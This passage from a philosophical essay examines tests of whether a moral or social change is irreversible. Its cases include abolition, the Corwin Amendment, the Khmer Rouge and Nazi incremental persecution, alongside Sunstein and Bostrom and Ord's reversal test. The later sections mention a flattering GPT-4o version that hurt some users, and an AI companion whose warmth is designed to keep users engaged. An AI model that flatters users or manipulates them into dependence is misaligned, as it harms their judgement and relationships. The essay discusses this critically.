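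Defenders of the test can reply that a false alarm leads only to a closer look. The respectful man can explain what changed his mind, and anyone can check whether his colleagues are as decent as he says. This is a fair answer when the closer look takes a week, but delaying some changes to take a closer look would do great harm.

### The abolition of slavery

Abolition was easy to reverse in some places and hard in others. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. In Guadeloupe, people who had been legally free for eight years became slaves again, and slavery there lasted until 1848. The United States abolished slavery by constitutional amendment in 1865. Hardly anyone wants to repeal that amendment, and doing so would take two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 13 of today's 50 states could block it.

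The test would therefore have passed French abolition and given a warning about American abolition. Yet the French version was worse because Napoleon could undo it, and few people today would want abolition to have been more reversible than it was. Even American abolition was too easy to get around, because the Thirteenth Amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. Southern states used this exception to lease convicts, most of them Black, to private employers.

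Defenders of the test can reply that the harm from not reversing a change counts only in proportion to the chance that the change is bad, as in the decision about the AI assistant. If abolition was very unlikely to be a mistake, its permanence was only a very weak reason against it.

But slave owners were just as sure that abolition was a mistake. An assessor in 1860 needed evidence other than her own moral confidence, and Mill's judges, who in this case were people who had lived both in slavery and in freedom, could have supplied some. Few slave owners qualified, because few had ever been slaves. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, spent decades campaigning against it. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, former slaves fought Napoleon's army when it threatened to re-enslave them, and founded Haiti in 1804.

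Slaves who said they were content, as owners sometimes claimed they were, may have spoken out of fear or resignation. Elster argues that satisfaction is a poor guide in such cases, because if people adapted to anything, every policy would satisfy them equally. According to Mongin, Elster also treats a preference for something people cannot have as a sign of free judgement, because it shows they have not adjusted their wishes to their circumstances. Slaves who longed for freedom with no hope of getting it met this standard.

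Mongin objects that the check may require people to judge a society that has never existed. In Elster's own example, workers after the Industrial Revolution might compare existing factories with a fairer industrial order that nobody had lived in. The objection is weaker in the case of slavery, because slaves could see free people every day.

### Rights that are meant to be hard to remove

People entrench rights so that a later majority will find it difficult to remove them, so a successful bill of rights will always look alarming to an assessor who considers only the chance of repeal. The right to vote shows why people may want rights to be hard to remove. Suppose 52 of a country's 100 voters vote to take the vote away from 30 of the other 48. Before this decision, opponents needed to persuade only three of the 52 to get a majority of 51. Afterwards, only 18 of the remaining 70 voters are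 opponents, so they must persuade 18 of the 52 to reach a majority of 36. Making the right to vote hard to remove keeps this decision, and every later one, easier to correct.

Germany's unamendable protection of democracy works the same way. A permanent rule that preserves other people's power to object and undo mistakes is a sign of a false alarm.

Congress also once tried to entrench slavery. In March 1861, on the eve of the Civil War, it approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the war intervened and it never took effect. Its supporters could have described it as protecting established rights, but enslaved people, whom it would have harmed most, had no vote and no legal way to challenge it. Defenders of the test would therefore still apply it to a proposed right.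 They can support entrenching the right to vote and reject the Corwin Amendment while accepting that both would be hard to reverse.

### Harm that comes before the reversal

The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia in April 1975. They emptied the cities, abolished money, closed the schools and suppressed Buddhism, trying to replace the country's whole way of life. The Vietnamese army drove them out in January 1979. Money returned the following year, and schools and temples reopened. The regime had caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people.

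If an assessor in 1975 had defined return as the restoration of money, schools and religious practice within ten years, a correct forecast would have reassured her. She would have overlooked the yearly rate of harm, which the rough formula for expected damage multiplies by duration. A mistake that does 1 unit of harm a year for fifty years does 50 units, while one that does 100 units a year for four years does 400. The warning sign is the harm expected in the first year or two, especially harm to people whom no later change of values can help.

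Some defenders might redefine return to include undoing the damage. By that standard the Khmer Rouge would fail the test, but so would any change that killed even one person. Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every death is irreversible, as is the destruction of a refrigerator. It is more useful to estimate separately how likely people are to go back and how much harm they will suffer first. Sunstein had already proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), and a change can call for precautions under either.

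### Changes made in small steps

In April 1933 the Nazi government dismissed most Jewish civil servants but exempted those who had fought at the front in the First World War. In 1935 it stripped German Jews of their citizenship. In 1938 it closed their remaining shops, and in October 1941 it began deporting them to ghettos and killing sites in the east. A later government could have repealed any of the early decrees in a day. Someone who asked only whether the latest decree was reversible could have answered yes year after year, while the public grew used to treating Jews as outsiders and the officials most likely to object lost their posts.

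An assessor can easily miss a dangerous change if she compares each year only with the one before. Suppose 80 per cent of a population object to persecuting a minority, and the figure falls by four points a year. If she gives a warning only when it falls by more than five points in a year, she will never give one, even though the figure reaches 40 per cent after ten years. She would give a warning in the second year if she applied the same five-point threshold to the total fall from the original 80 per cent.

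The test can miss the danger in a series of small steps when an assessor judges each step separately. She should instead compare the outcome of the whole likely sequence with the situation before the first step, and estimate the chance of returning to that situation. A small step deserves most suspicion when it makes the next one easier, as each extension of power did for the leaders in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". Defenders of the test can fairly blame the missed danger on how the test was applied. But sequences are harder to forecast than single steps, and an assessor who treats every small step as the start of a catastrophe will raise false alarms about ordinary reforms.

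### Refusing a change can also be final

Sunstein observes that every decision is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how someone describes it. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, so a test that flagged every irreversible act would flag everything and be useless.

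Sunstein narrows the idea by requiring the permanent change to be for the worse and reasonably large. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but that does not justify a policy of protecting wisdom teeth. He describes a second meaning of irreversibility, in which people lose something that no amount of another good can replace. The end of Catharism fits this meaning because, like money after the extinction of a species, wealth could not replace the religion, even if southern France became richer afterwards.

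A harder problem is that every option may cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's main example is climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and a country that gives up coal may rely more on nuclear power, which also has lasting risks. The same is true of moral change. In April 1791 the British House of Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade by 163 votes to 88. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, but by then British ships had carried hundreds of thousands more Africans into slavery, a harm that reversing the vote could not undo.

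An assessor should also estimate the harm if refusing is the mistake. Suppose changing has a 10 per cent chance of being a permanent mistake that does 100 units of harm, and refusing has a 50 per cent chance of being one that does 40. The average loss is 10 for changing and 20 for refusing, so refusing is more dangerous even though changing has the worst possible outcome.

### Does the test favour the status quo?

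Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying extra to "freeze the status quo" while people learn more. Critics may suspect that some assessors simply prefer things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, review evidence that this bias is common. In one study, California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and only 5.7 per cent chose a cheaper, less reliable service. Among those who already had that less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

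This bias affects the estimate of reversibility as well as the verdict. Once a change has happened, the new values become the status quo, and people may decline to go back for that reason alone. Their reluctance is therefore weak evidence either that they have learned something or that the change has locked them in.

Bostrom and Ord devised their test for arguments about raising human intelligence. When someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, Bostrom and Ord ask her whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she should explain why the present level is the best one nearby. Most levels of most quantities are not the best nearby, so they suspect bias if she has no explanation.

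In the town deciding on a casino, opponents might say that the casino would permanently lower the share of residents who disapprove of gambling from 70 to 60 per cent, and that they object because the change would be permanent. If they would welcome a school campaign that permanently raised the share to 80 per cent, they object only to people approving of gambling, not to permanence. They may be right that gambling is wrong, but they should argue for that view directly.

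If they reject both changes, they need a reason. They might say that generations of experience have brought the town to the right level. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument about biology, that evolution has already set traits at the best value, and reply that a trait suited to an old environment may not suit a new one. A norm that formed before phone betting may be out of date in the same way.

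A better reason is option value. If someone is trying to find out which change would be an improvement, opponents can reject both for now without claiming that 70 per cent is ideal.

Opponents might also object to the cost and disruption of changing. To address this objection, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that people use a permanent gene therapy to stay as intelligent as before. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence begins to rise. Hardly anyone would pour poison back into the water to stop the rise. They infer that the higher level of intelligence is better, and that people should have been willing to accept it even if there had been no poison.

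Suppose gambling advertisements threaten to lower disapproval in the town to 60 per cent, and a permanent school programme would keep it at 70. If the government later bans the advertisements, disapproval will rise to 80. Residents who would not then pay for a pro-gambling campaign to bring it back to 70 have little reason to reject 80 per cent now. But some might well want to bring it down, because they think 80 per cent makes the town intolerant. They would pass the reversal test, because they still prefer 70 per cent when staying there takes effort.

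### Irreversibility as a threshold for governing AI

A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 would use irreversibility to decide how governments deal with harm from AI. Governments usually wait for harm, investigate and then impose a remedy. Under the proposal, they would instead try to prevent harm when three conditions hold: nobody can restore the affected system to an equivalent state, the harm damages trust or standing across many settings, and it spreads faster than anyone can correct it. The main examples are large-scale AI-generated misinformation and defamation. Preventive measures might include human review when a system is uncertain, deliberate delays in automated decisions and proof of where content came from.

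The proposal improves on a simple test of reversibility by also accounting for how far and how fast harm spreads. It divides harms among institutions. For example, repairable harms stay with product safety regulators, while irreversible but local ones fall under strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not careless.

Abolition permanently changed people's standing across a whole society, and ideas about it spread faster than slave owners could answer them. It would therefore meet the test's threshold unless someone had already decided that it was not a harm. That decision is usually easy for false accusations, but it is often the whole dispute when values change. The test would also leave severe but repairable harm to the ordinary rules, which act after the event. The flattering version of GPT-4o was gone within days, so it would probably have fallen below the threshold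 however badly its advice had hurt some users.

A further difficulty is that once a harm has visibly met all three conditions, it is too late to prevent. Prevention must come earlier, as the proposal states, so officials would have to act on the probability of harm. A 40 per cent chance of permanent harm to millions may justify more precaution than a 90 per cent chance of permanent harm to ten people. The three conditions therefore give officials good reason to investigate a system before its release, but are a poor way to decide which changes to prevent.

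### Three further questions

An assessor can correct many of these errors by asking three more questions whenever the chance of return is low.

First, did people reach their new values with the alternatives in view? Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences are bad because their cause has to stay hidden from the person who has them. The fox in Aesop's fable could hardly keep believing the grapes were sour if he admitted he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. Colburn sees no threat to autonomy when someone deliberately learns to enjoy what she can afford, because she knows what she is doing. An assessor can tell people what seems to have changed their values and see whether they still hold the new ones. For example, the assessor could tell users of an AI companion that its warmth was designed to keep them talking.

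Second, would informed people who know both states go back? No such people exist yet for an unprecedented change, so a company might have to start with a small group and give its members a long break before asking them. The assessor should also decide beforehand who counts as informed. Otherwise she may dismiss everyone who disagrees with her as ignorant or captured.

Third, does the change leave people able to criticise it? They need to know of other ways to live, be free to argue for them, and have some way to act on those arguments. The table applies these questions to three changes that would be hard to reverse.

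| Change | Alternatives in view? | Would people who know both go back? | Can people still criticise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American abolition | Yes, after decades of public argument | Former slaves had every reason not to | Yes, and former slaves could join the argument more freely |
| The Corwin Amendment, if ratified | Yes for Congress, but slaves had no say | People who had escaped slavery wanted to end it | In free states, but Congress could not have acted on the criticism |
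| An AI assistant that users come to prefer to their friends | Only if they know how it is changing them | Unknown until some have had a long break | Less easily, if they have lost touch with friends who might object |

Good answers to all three questions should make an assessor much less worried about a low chance of return. A bad answer to the third is the most serious, because people who cannot criticise a change are unlikely to discover that the assessor was wrong about the other two. She still needs a separate estimate of early harm, because much of the harm can happen before she could find and interview people who knew both states, as most of the Khmer Rouge's killing would have.
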